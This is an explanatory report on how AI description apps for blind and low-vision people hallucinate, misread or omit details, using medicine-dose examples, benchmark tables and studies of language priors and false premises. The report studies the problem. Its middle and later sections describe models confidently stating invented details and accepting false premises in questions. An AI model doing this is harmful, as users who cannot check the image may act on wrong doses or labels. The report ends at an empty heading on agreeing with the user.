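# Hallucination in AI Description Tools for Blind and Low-Vision People: Hazards and Safeguards

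## AI description tools for blind people and the kinds of error they make

An AI description tool is an app or wearable device that describes, reads or answers questions about whatever its camera captures. Most current tools run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use these tools to read letters and food packets, tell tins apart and find out what is in a room. BLV people include those with no sight and those with too little sight to check a picture or printed label reliably by eye. About 43 million people worldwide are blind and 295 million have a moderate to severe vision impairment, according to *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a survey of navigation aids by Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026).

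Descriptions generated by vision-language models sometimes include details that the picture does not show. A sighted user can catch these errors by looking at the object, but a blind user often has nothing to check the description against.

### From the photograph to the dose

A blind woman might keep two boxes of celecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, in the same drawer, one with 100 mg capsules and the other with 200 mg. The boxes feel identical and neither has braille. To check the dose, she photographs one with Be My AI, the photo-description feature of the app Be My Eyes. Be My Eyes tells its users not to do this with medicines. However, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a two-week diary study with 20 blind and low-vision participants, found people asking a similar app to identify medications and confirm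 dosages.

*Using Be My AI*, a help page from Be My Eyes, describes much of what happens next. If the room is dark, the app switches on the flash. It sends the picture to OpenAI, whose GPT model produces the description, so the feature needs an internet connection.

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its shapes, colours and lettering. The language model takes in those numbers along with the user's question, or with a standing instruction to describe the picture if the user hasn't asked one. It then builds the reply a word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation given the picture and the words so far. If the picture shows a medicine box, the model generates the "100" in "100 mg" in the same way as it generates "the" and "box". The basic design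 has no step for checking the finished reply against the picture.

Be My Eyes waits until a reply is complete before delivering it, to suit screen readers, the programs that speak on-screen text aloud. VoiceOver on an iPhone or TalkBack on an Android phone then reads the reply, or the app uses its own voice if the user has no screen reader. A user who needs 200 mg of a medicine relies on the spoken reply alone, so she takes two capsules if she hears that each contains 100 mg, and one if she hears 200 mg.

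### Human helpers and the first apps

Before AI models could describe photographs for blind people, sighted people did so online. VizWiz, an early research system, let a blind person send one photograph and a recorded question to sighted helpers, who often replied only after a delay. A single exchange was enough for a tin of soup but not for a thermostat with several dials.

Live video removed both limits, and help given over a video call is now called remote sighted assistance. Be My Eyes began this way. Mike Buckley of Be My Eyes told Hadley, an organisation for people with vision loss, that the founder, Hans, was a Danish furniture craftsman who was losing his sight and who, in about 2013, grew frustrated at having to phone family and friends for help. The volunteer sees through the user's phone camera while the two talk, and Be My Eyes puts the average wait at under ten seconds. Its volunteers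 are untrained, while the rival service Aira employs professionals it calls visual interpreters. According to Aira, the interpreter sees the live video and the caller's location on a dashboard, and can consult maps or search the web while talking.

Apps that described pictures automatically developed alongside these services. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues count TapTapSee and Microsoft's Seeing AI among the first to offer BLV users descriptions on demand. Facebook was already generating descriptions of pictures on its own network when Seeing AI came out for the iPhone in July 2017. Seeing AI read short text aloud, guided the user towards a barcode with beeps, and described people and scenes. In a demonstration video reported by Fortune (2017), it described a smiling woman as "28 year old female wearing glasses looking happy." Microsoft's launch post called the scene feature "experimental".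 Gonzalez Penuela and some of the same colleagues later tested an app built on Microsoft's captioning models, the generation before vision-language chatbots, and found that only 32% of its 316 descriptions matched how a person would have described the scene. Granquist and colleagues, whose results Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite, found that Seeing AI and the clip-on camera OrCam read every word of flat print such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

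AI description tools changed with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Be My AI, which was built on GPT-4, was officially released on 25 September that year. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first publicly available system of its type designed for people with visual impairments. Users could ask Be My AI as many questions as they liked about a description, in ordinary language, whereas Seeing AI's early scene feature gave only a caption.

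Descriptions also became much more accurate. On a three-point scale, the older captioning app averaged 1.96 and the app in the 2026 diary study averaged 2.9. The newer app used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The two studies used different photographs, so the gain is approximate, but it is too large for that difference alone to explain.

### What the tools offer in late 2026

Be My AI is free and runs on iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. It works only with still pictures. Users can add photographs from other angles, or call a volunteer if the answer does not satisfy them. Be My Eyes' *Be My AI Image to text assistance* says that the app uses OpenAI's GPT but does not give the version, so an error rate measured on one GPT model may not apply to the app on a given day.

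Seeing AI, now also on Android, still has separate channels for short text, documents, products and scenes, and Microsoft has added a chat function for finding information in a scanned document. Envision, a maker of assistive technology, offers a conversational assistant, Ally, as a phone app and on glasses. Envision (2025) announced a lighter pair, the Ally Solos Glasses, for delivery from October 2025. Envision's sample questions for wearers include whether any boxes are blocking the aisle, which is more relevant to safety than whether socks match.

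Mainstream glasses now offer similar help. Disability World's *Assistive technology for blind people* describes how a wearer of Ray-Ban Meta glasses can say a phrase to reach a Be My Eyes volunteer, or ask Meta's assistant what is in front of her. Other developers add their own software. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) reports that the entrepreneur's app, ScribeMe, gave his sister Karen Morad, who is also blind, a running commentary through Meta glasses on a safari in Kenya, including how far away the animals were and what they were doing.

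Google's Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini Live assistant that launched on 1 October 2026, also works on live video. It describes the camera view as it changes and gives spoken directions for a better shot, such as panning right or stepping back, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*. Human and automatic description services have now largely merged. Google developed Guided Vision with Aira and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers, and Aira has its own AI feature, Access AI. By 2024, Aira was offering users a free check of Access AI's answers by an interpreter.

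Errors are harder to deal with in live description than in the description of a photograph, which is a single reply that the user can replay and question. Live commentary keeps producing statements about a scene that has already changed, and users will recheck few of them.

### One photograph, four answers

Suppose the woman's photograph shows the front of the 100 mg box, with the drug's name and strength in plain view. The expiry date is on an end flap, outside the picture. She asks what the box is. The table gives four replies she might hear.

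| Reply | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib 100 mg capsules, expiry date March 2027 | Hallucination | No date appears in the picture |
| Celecoxib 200 mg capsules | Misreading | The strength is in the picture, and the reply gets it wrong |
| A white and blue box of celecoxib capsules on a wooden table | Omission | Every word is true, but the strength is missing |
| The label is not clear enough to read; please take another photo | Abstention | The reply makes no claim about the box |

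A hallucination is a statement with no matching evidence in the image. A misreading is a wrong report of something that is in the image. An omission is a true answer that leaves out something the user needs. Abstention means declining to answer, either because the evidence is insufficient or because a rule forbids answering.

The first two kinds of error can differ only slightly. If the flap had been in the picture but its date had been smudged, "March 2027" would count as a misreading. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A sharper photograph of the same side may correct a misreading, but it cannot correct the invented date, because the true date is on a part of the box that was not in the picture.

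Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Xie and colleagues use it for details that do not exist, such as an object absent from the scene. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also count misreadings, such as a 100 mg dose on a medicine label reported as 200 mg. Their figure of 22.2% wrong answers to follow-up questions therefore includes both misreadings and inventions, and comparing it with a hallucination rate from a study with a narrower definition would be misleading.

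Omission may well be a more common problem than hallucination, but it gets less attention, probably because no sentence in the reply is false. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific information they want. The diary study also suggests that descriptions often leave out what users need, since participants asked follow-up questions in 375 of 551 entries, typically to get a less prominent detail or to have text read out word for word.

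Users can ask a follow-up question when a description omits something, but the answer may be wrong. In the diary study, the opening descriptions scored close to the maximum for accuracy, and the wrong answers were concentrated in the conversation that followed. The woman who hears about a white and blue box and asks for the strength is moving from the model's stronger task to its weaker one. Users also can't ask about a detail they don't know is there, such as a warning sticker that the description leaves out.

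Abstaining is an error only when the evidence was good enough for an answer. It is the right reply when a label is illegible, and Be My Eyes similarly tells its human volunteers that it is fine to say "I'm not sure" and that "Honesty is always better than a guess." The app in the diary study abstained on 10.8% of follow-up requests, sometimes for reasons unrelated to picture quality. It declined to read names or addresses on letters for some participants, but for others it read out salary details and medical labels that included their full names. Refusals can also come from rules set outside the model. Be My AI does not describe faces for users in Illinois because Be My Eyes is wary of the state's law on biometric data. Policy refusals and refusals caused by blur can sound alike to users, though only blur gives them a reason to take another picture.

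### How a screen reader's mistakes differ

AI description errors differ from the synthetic speech errors that blind computer users have lived with for decades, because a screen reader works from text that already exists. On a pharmacy's website, "100 mg" is a string of characters that the screen reader converts into sound. The voice may mispronounce the drug's name or run the number into the next word, but the characters don't change. The user can go back, slow the speech down, step through the line letter by letter or read it on a braille display, and each time she reaches the same text that a sighted visitor sees, including any mistakes in it.

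She can do all of this with Be My AI's reply too, but it will not help her. Reading the reply letter by letter confirms only that the model produced a 2 and two zeros, not that these match the box. The description is often the only account of the box she has, and if she asks again about the same photograph, the same model answers and may well repeat its mistake.

The same program increasingly produces both kinds of speech. Apple (2026) has announced an Image Explorer for VoiceOver that uses its AI models to describe images anywhere on the device, including scanned bills and personal records. TalkBack has similar features through Google's Gemini, and JAWS, a paid screen reader for Windows, uses ChatGPT and Claude. A user listening to a bill may be hearing its actual text or a model's description of a scan. The voice is the same in both cases, and the user can check only the actual text against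 the original by ear.

### Partial sight

Having some vision does not reliably allow a person to check a description. People with low vision use the same tools, and made up four of the 14 Be My AI users whom Xie and colleagues interviewed. Someone with low vision may recognise the celecoxib box by its colour but be unable to read the digit that determines the dose. That much sight is enough to catch gross errors, such as a description of the wrong object, but not small ones.

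In Apple's promotional film *All Day Long*, a woman with low vision holds an iPhone in front of a pregnancy test and asks for a description. The Magnifier app replies that the result window has two vertical red lines. She can find the test and aim the camera without help, but if she cannot make out the lines, she depends on the phone for the result as much as a blind woman would.

Light matters as much as print size when a person with low vision reads a label. Someone who can read it with a magnifier beside a window may be unable to in a dim bathroom at night. Dim light also degrades the photograph, so the model gets its worst images when the user is least able to check its description. In earlier interviews, reviewed by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, Xie and colleagues found hallucinations and missing details in everyday use. These problems were prevalent with blurry and low-light pictures,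 which are common among the photographs that blind and low-vision people take.

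## How poor photographs lead to wrong identifications

### Taking a photograph without sight

A blind person photographing a medicine box has to judge the aim, distance and focus by touch and memory, whereas a sighted person can correct them by looking at the screen. She may hold the box in one hand and the phone in the other, unaware that her thumb covers the printed strength or that the top of the box is outside the picture. If she brings the phone close to fill the frame, the camera may fail to focus. Many boxes and tins feel the same whichever way up they are held, so she may photograph the label sideways. If she is totally blind, she may not know that the light is off.

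*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI description tools in the United States in March 2025. Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a product described. Most needed two or three photographs, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. Some had other disabilities that made it hard to hold the phone still, and said they had to control their breathing to prevent blur.

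Flawed photographs are common. Garg and colleagues used VizWiz, a large collection of photographs taken by blind people, in which crowdworkers had marked the faults. Of the pictures that contained text and that people could still caption, 5,432 had a fault that at least four of five crowdworkers agreed on, and only 2,599 were clean.

### What each fault removes

Blur smears the light from each point into its neighbours, so any line thinner than the smear disappears. A one-millimetre smear leaves a brand name in two-centimetre letters readable, but not the flavour or dose in small type beneath it. Garg and colleagues reproduce a blurred photograph of a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets. Two of the four models they tested recovered "Lemonhead" but not "Chewy" or "& Friends". On a medicine box, the same amount of blur could leave the drug's name readable but not its strength.

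A badly framed photograph can be perfectly sharp, but part of the label lies outside it and the model can only infer that part from the rest. This works when the remaining fragment is distinctive. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both identified a packet of Tide Pods detergent from "Tid" and "DS". However, when the missing part was the brand name on a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, GPT-4.1 gave Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models gave Pepsi. (Why models fill such gaps at all is the subject of the next section.)

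The models read small print less reliably when it was sideways, even though every letter was still in the picture. Rotation affected large logos less. Only Gemini correctly identified a rotated pod of Bigelow herb tea.

### A test on 1,859 product photographs

To measure how much these faults matter, Garg and colleagues selected 1,859 VizWiz photographs that each showed a single identifiable product. Of these, 729 were clean and 1,130 had at least one clear fault. They recorded the product, brand and variety in each picture, such as cereal, Cheerios and Honey Nut. Four models from 2024 and 2025 then described every photograph. The researchers included GPT-4.1 because Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT all used OpenAI models of the GPT-4 class. The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B.

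Four researchers judged all 7,436 descriptions by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one, because automatic caption scores can be high even when a fluent description names the wrong product. To count as correct, a description had to have the right product, brand and variety. The researchers accepted small spelling mistakes and synonyms, but not "grilled chicken" for fried chicken. They agreed closely on a trial set of 200 descriptions (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement).

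The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model identified correctly.

| Fault | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Misframing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and misframing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
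| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Misframing and rotation | 146 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| Blur, misframing and rotation | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| Any two or more faults | 670 | 69.4 | 66.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 |
| All flawed photographs | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

GPT-4.1 failed on about one in 66 clean photographs and one in four flawed ones. Its accuracy fell to 69.4% on photographs with more than one fault, which made up 670 of the 1,130 flawed photographs. It did worse on photographs with blur and rotation than on those with all three faults, but some groups are too small to rank, so this difference may be chance.

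The downloadable models did much worse on flawed photographs. Many of the survey's respondents worried about privacy, and a model that runs on the user's own equipment doesn't send photographs of her letters and medicines to a company. But the two in this test were the worst at handling the kind of photographs she is likely to take.

Curved labels caused less trouble than expected. GPT-4.1 identified 98.8% of products with rounded labels in clean photographs, although earlier apps had read only 13% of the words on curved surfaces. The two figures measure different things, because a model can identify a tin from the front alone but has to follow the text round the side of a pill bottle to read the directions.

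### Working through the regression

Because faults often occur together, the table cannot show how much each contributes. Garg and colleagues separated their effects with a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up the effects of several factors on the log-odds of a correct answer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If the log-odds are *x*, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

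GPT-4.1 identifies 97% of products correctly (log-odds of 3.64) when the photograph is clean and the product has neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. Blur alone subtracts 2.14 from the log-odds, which lowers accuracy to 82%. Misframing alone subtracts 1.86, lowering accuracy to 86%, and rotation alone subtracts 1.58, lowering it to 89%.

If the effects of blur and misframing simply added up, a photograph with both would have log-odds of −0.36, and GPT-4.1 would be right only 41% of the time. It does much better than that, so the regression includes an interaction term, a correction that applies only when both faults are present:

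3.64 − 2.14 − 1.86 + 1.19 = 0.83

This gives about 2.3 right answers for each wrong one, or 70%, close to the 71.1% in the table.

The plus sign means that the harms from blur and misframing overlap, not that misframing helps a blurred photograph. If blur has already made the small print illegible, cutting it off does little further harm. Misframing still lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points whether the photograph is sharp (97% to 86%) or blurred (82% to 70%), so Garg and colleagues seem to go too far when they suggest that once a picture is bad enough, models do poorly whatever else is wrong with it. Misframing does have a smaller effect on the odds of a correct identification when the photograph is blurred, reducing them by about half, compared with 84% when it is sharp. For a user, the percentage points matter more, and by that measure a blurred photograph is as much worth reframing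 as a sharp one.

In the paper's main results, blur reduced the odds of a correct identification by 88.3%. This figure is easy to mistake for the fall in accuracy, which was about 16 percentage points for GPT-4.1.

In separate regressions for each model, blur did the most harm to GPT-4.1 and Llama, misframing to Gemini, and rotation to Molmo. An app that changes its underlying model may therefore get different photographs wrong, and users may not know that the model has changed.

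### How far the figures apply

The test understates the problem in one respect. Garg and colleagues kept only photographs that at least three of five crowdworkers could caption and whose product the researchers could identify, so a sighted person could have used every picture in the test. Blind people also take many worse photographs. Davis and colleagues examined 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packaging and found only 46% legible.

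The scoring was also lenient about details other than product, brand and variety. For one photograph of Mucinex, a cough medicine, GPT-4.1's description gave 14 tablets and Gemini's gave 10, but both counted as correct. The test does not cover expiry dates or ingredient lists because the researchers could not code them reliably.

However, not every failure in this test was a false statement. In a second photograph of the same box, with half of the "M" out of view, GPT-4.1 and Gemini both named Mucinex but left out "maximum strength". When GPT-4.1 described a blurred pot of yoghurt and added that the brand was not identifiable, that also counted as a failure. The models were also instructed not to mention blur or partly visible objects, so they had little chance to warn anyone. GPT-4.1's failures on 25% of the flawed photographs therefore include false, incomplete and cautious replies, which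 the accuracy figures do not separate.

The models are also old, and no one appears to have published results for newer ones on the same photographs. The closest evidence is in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, for which Chen (2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on greyscale photographs of objects at eight levels of blur. Four sighted people had named the same kinds of object after seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. Blur made every model less accurate. Seven models, including those three, lost as much accuracy as people did, and no model tolerated more blur than people did.

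This is fairly encouraging for product photographs, since people could identify everything in the earlier test and a model that matches them should recover much of the lost accuracy. But Chen's models were tested on only 16 kinds of object, and an object's outline stays recognisable under blur that would make the flavour on a packet unreadable. The result also suggests that if a sighted person cannot make out the dose in a photograph, a better model probably can't either.

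Other tests from 2026 used scientific images, which are a poor substitute for photographs of tins and packets. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) reports that rotating scientific figures lowered models' quality scores by an average of 19.4 points. Blurring a detail lowered the best models' scores by 8 to 10 points when they could not infer it from the rest of the figure, and by 1 to 3 points when they could. If a medicine's strength is blurred, a model usually cannot infer it, because little else on the front of the box reveals it.

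*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that newer models always cope better with poor images. When the images in a set of chemistry questions were blurred, rotated, cropped or faded, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 85% to 80%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 59% to 44%. However, Opus scored zero on another set with undamaged images, which is worse than guessing, so its scores may reflect something other than how well it reads images.

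### Beeps and requests for another photograph

Camera guidance is meant to prevent wrong identifications by improving the photograph. Seeing AI beeps as an object or barcode comes into view. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 14 people commented favourably on the beeps and 27 had negative or mixed experiences. One called the process "a game of hot and cold". The beeps indicate that the barcode is close, but not which way to turn a tin to find it. Some respondents also found that the app pushed them to fit the whole object into the picture when they wanted only a small part of it.

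Be My AI gives feedback after the user takes the photograph. It may suggest taking a new picture or calling a volunteer, and users can ask whether the item is in focus. Of the 47 people who commented on this feedback, 26 were positive.

Such requests can depend on a single line in the developer's standing instructions to the model. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) reproduces instructions for an assistant to a blind person, which permit the model to ask for "a new picture from a different angle" if it cannot solve the problem. The model must then judge when to ask, and models may be poor at this. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a definite answer to a blurry or ambiguous image as a type of failure. In its tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both often missed such failures when checking other models' replies.

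Garg and colleagues asked respondents how much each fault harmed descriptions and how well their tools helped them assess it. Both scales ran from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent).

| Fault | Harm to the description | Help in assessing it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 3.54 | 2.75 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| Distance from the object | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Position of the hand | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Lighting | 3.15 | 2.35 |
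| Rotation | 3.13 | 2.58 |

The tools helped least with distance and hand position, which users considered almost as harmful as blur. Be My AI scored higher than Seeing AI for help with blur (2.92 against 2.27) and with hands covering the product (2.26 against 1.81).

### Why "the photo is unclear" is not enough

An unclear photograph can have several causes, and their remedies conflict. If the phone was too close to focus, the user should move it back, but if it was so far away that the print is tiny, she should move it closer. A dark picture needs more light, while glare on a shiny packet may need less. A sighted person can usually tell these problems apart at a glance, but a blind user who hears only that the photo is unclear has to guess what to change and try again.

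Garg and colleagues' respondents were, on average, between slightly and somewhat confident that they knew why a photograph had failed, and only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident. "You have to tell someone how to fix it," one said, adding that many users have been blind since birth and have no experience of how photographs work. Blind and low-vision people gave similar answers in a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analyse in *Innovation for Access*. One participant, who is totally blind, wanted instructions such as "move the camera left or right" and complained of always being told that there was too little light when there should have been enough.

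Early vision-language models could not give such instructions. In *VIAssist* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4V a photograph that missed a street sign and asked how to retake it. The model advised pointing the camera directly at the sign instead of the ground and, if the user could not get closer, zooming in while keeping the sign within the frame. For text on a wall, it advised checking afterwards that the text in the picture was readable. Following this advice requires sight. Xie and colleagues similarly found that Be My AI could recognise that a picture was deficient but not explain how to adjust the camera.

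*Right this way* (2024) turned the problem into a test where the model must give the direction to move the camera. The correct direction was left or right in 68% of cases. The task is feasible when a word runs off the edge of the picture, because the cut shows where the rest is, but if the label is on the other side of a tin, nothing in the picture shows which way to turn it.

Live guidance lets users correct their aim before taking a photograph. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype for blind people who sell goods online. The prototype locates the item ten times a second and announces its position on a three-by-three grid, and the user taps once the item is centred. When four blind or low-vision people tried it, their photographs were off-centre by an average of 46 pixels, compared with 123 with Seeing AI and 127 with an iPad's ordinary camera. Four people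 are too few to establish how much the prototype helps, and a photograph of a well-centred tin may still be blurred or show the wrong side. Google's Guided Vision also gives spoken aiming directions, but neither survey covers them because it came out after both.

Better guidance will not help everyone, since a person whose hands shake may understand an instruction but be unable to follow it. Partly for this reason, Garg and colleagues argue that developers should first make the models more robust, for example by training them on deliberately degraded pictures. They also suggest repairing a photograph before the model describes it, for example by generating several possible versions of a missing part. Generating missing parts could be risky for medicines, because a guessed dose would look like a printed one. Rotation is easier to repair, because software can turn the picture upright without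 adding any content.

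## Why a model describes things the picture does not show

When part of a label is missing from a photograph, a model may fill the gap with a likely word, as when the pack of Sprite Zero was identified as Pepsi. The same process produces its correct answers.

### How a model builds its reply

A vision-language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, based on the image, the question and the reply so far. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Because the model builds its reply one token at a time, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

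p(reply | image, question) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, image, question)

Here yₜ is the token at position *t*, and ∏ₜ means multiplying over all positions from first to last.

The image affects the reply only by making some tokens more likely. The words already in the reply do the same, so an early mistake influences everything after it. If the model has wrongly produced "200" for the strength of a medicine, it may then call the capsules the stronger version.

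### When expectation outweighs the picture

An ideal reader of a blurred label would combine the picture with background knowledge, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for doing so:

odds after seeing the picture = odds from text alone × strength of the visual evidence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 mg appears 2.7 times as often as 100 mg in text about celecoxib. A sharp photograph of the 100 mg box might favour 100 mg by 1,000 to 1, which easily outweighs that difference. A blurred one might favour 100 mg by only 2.2 to 1, which leaves 200 mg ahead by about 1.2 to 1. "200 mg" is then a reasonable guess, but it is based mostly on other text, and the user asked for a reading of the label.

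Researchers call such learned expectations language priors. They are often helpful, and probably explain how two models could recognise Tide Pods from "Tid" and "DS". But models also follow them when the picture is clear. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of AI-generated pictures. Each pair had one ordinary picture and one with the wrong number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. People who saw the altered pictures for a few seconds counted correctly 97.5% of the time. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

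The models did worst on pictures with a part removed, giving the usual number for about two-thirds of them, compared with 22% to 36% of pictures with a part added. A blind person would want to know that a chair is missing a leg, but these results suggest that a model may well describe it as an ordinary chair.

Some of these errors arise even though the model has encoded the right evidence. Alzahrani and colleagues made 14 models give more weight to the part in question, without adding any information, and accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points. Warning the models that counts might be unrealistic added 4.3 points. Both gains are small compared with a fall of 42 points, so most of the problem remains.

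What a model expects to see also affects how it reads text. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) shows vision-language models replacing deliberate misspellings with the correct spellings, while the paper's own text recogniser, which works without a language model, copies the misspellings exactly. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) found that models read real words in scenes accurately but failed on meaningless words that looked similar.

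### Detail lost before the answer begins

Many systems shrink a photograph before encoding it. If a picture is reduced from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a digit 20 pixels high shrinks to 5. A label that is sharp on the phone can therefore be barely legible when the model processes it.

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how models make up for lost visual detail. They tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page of text into a small number of visual tokens, lists of numbers that represent parts of the image. On ordinary English, the model read with 88% precision in its most compressed mode and 98% in its least compressed. On random letters, where knowledge of English is no help, precision fell to 20% in the most compressed mode and 62% in the least compressed. The model relied more on guessing from language when it had fewer visual tokens. In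 one sentence, it changed "Squeaker" to "Square".

DeepSeek-OCR is an extreme case because it is designed for compression. But the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL 7B also lost 51 points on random letters, while PaddleOCR-v5, which separates character recognition from language modelling, lost only 5. Batch numbers and expiry dates are more like random characters than English sentences, so a model that reads a bank letter perfectly may still misread them.

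Often, no one can tell from a reply which cause produced an error. Blur or a language prior can make a model read 100 mg as 200 mg, and the user hears the same words in both cases.

### Why the wording gives nothing away

Training rewards a model for likely continuations, so its mistakes are usually fluent and fit the context. It is unlikely to say that a celecoxib capsule contains 7,000 mg, which a user might question, but it could wrongly say 200 mg, which is a real strength. The user also hears "200 mg" in the same voice whether the model gave it a 55% or a 99% chance. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, write that such errors "carry no surface signal of their own unreliability".

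In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by asking models about pictures without supplying the pictures. The questions covered 20 subject areas, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of a kind common in model testing raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. The invented details included number plates and expiry dates, and the descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real pictures.

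A blind user could encounter this problem if her photograph failed to upload. An app can guard against that by checking that a picture has arrived, but it is harder to detect when the picture shows the wrong side of a box.

### Long answers

Longer descriptions contain more errors partly because they contain more statements. If each of 20 statements had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the description would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

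The picture also tends to have less influence as the reply grows. Models use attention weights to set how much each part of the image, the question and the earlier reply contributes to the next token. *IKOD* (2025) measured the share of attention on the image in eight models. Between the start and end of an answer, that share fell by 53% to 80% in seven models and by 26% in the other. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) found a statistical association between this decline and hallucination.

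A more direct test is to remove the picture and see how much the token probabilities change. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) by replacing the image features with zeros. In LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, a typical token in the first half of a description was about 1.5 times as likely with the picture as without it. In the second half, it was only 1.07 times as likely.

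Still, neither length nor fading attention fully explains the errors. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that the cause is pressure to give a complete and coherent answer after the model has run out of things it can recognise. They tested three older models on 500 photographs. Hallucinations appeared earlier in the reply when they cropped the photographs to about a third of their area, and also when they gave a model two sentences of description and asked for other details.

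This may help explain why the wrong answers in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues were concentrated in the follow-up questions. A user who has heard the main description and asks what else is there is making much the same request. Rephrasing the request may not expose an invention. When Zheng and colleagues gave each model five differently worded requests, about 70% of the mentions of invented objects involved objects that appeared in more than one reply.

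### Questions about things that are not there

A false premise is an assumption in the question that does not match the scene. Sighted people mostly ask about things they can see in a picture, but a blind person asks to find out what is there and has to base the question on memory, touch or expectation. "What is the expiry date?" assumes the date is on the side facing the camera. "Is the door to the left or right of the desk?" assumes both are in view.

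*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) lists false premises among the reasons a question about a picture may have no answer. Its example is asking a horse's colour when there is no horse. Unanswerable questions are common. For the *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), crowdworkers answered 31,173 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, and could mark a question as unanswerable or a picture as unsuitable. Of the 600 questions that *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) took from this set, 38% carried such labels. That figure includes blurred and badly aimed photographs, so false premises account for only part of it.

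Models often accept a question's false premise, especially if something in the picture resembles the missing object. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with four kinds of question about each of 258 photographs. The table gives average accuracy, with examples for a photograph that contains a newspaper but no magazine or television.

| What the question does | Example | Correct |
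|---|---|---|
| Asks whether a real object is present | Is there a newspaper? | 97.4% |
| Asks whether an absent look-alike is present | Is there a magazine? | 77.8% |
| Assumes that an absent, unrelated object is present | Is the television on the left or the right? | 72.8% |
| Assumes that an absent look-alike is present | Is the magazine on the left or the right? | 43.5% |

The models were much more likely to detect that there was no magazine when asked whether there was one. A blind user might therefore do better to ask whether an object is present before asking where it is, although she would have to suspect that it might be missing. Objects that look alike are also likely to cause confusion at home, where someone may ask about the shampoo while holding the conditioner.

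In the five models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without a reasoning mode, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 60.9% to 40.2% when the models reasoned before answering. The models tended to build on the false premise in the question and treat weak visual clues as support for it. In *CounterCount*, by contrast, reasoning raised the accuracy of four models on altered pictures by 3.8 points, perhaps because the counting questions contained no false premise to build on. Wang and colleagues' test did not include any GPT, Gemini or Claude model, so the size of the effect in the most widely used apps is unclear.

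### Agreeing with the user

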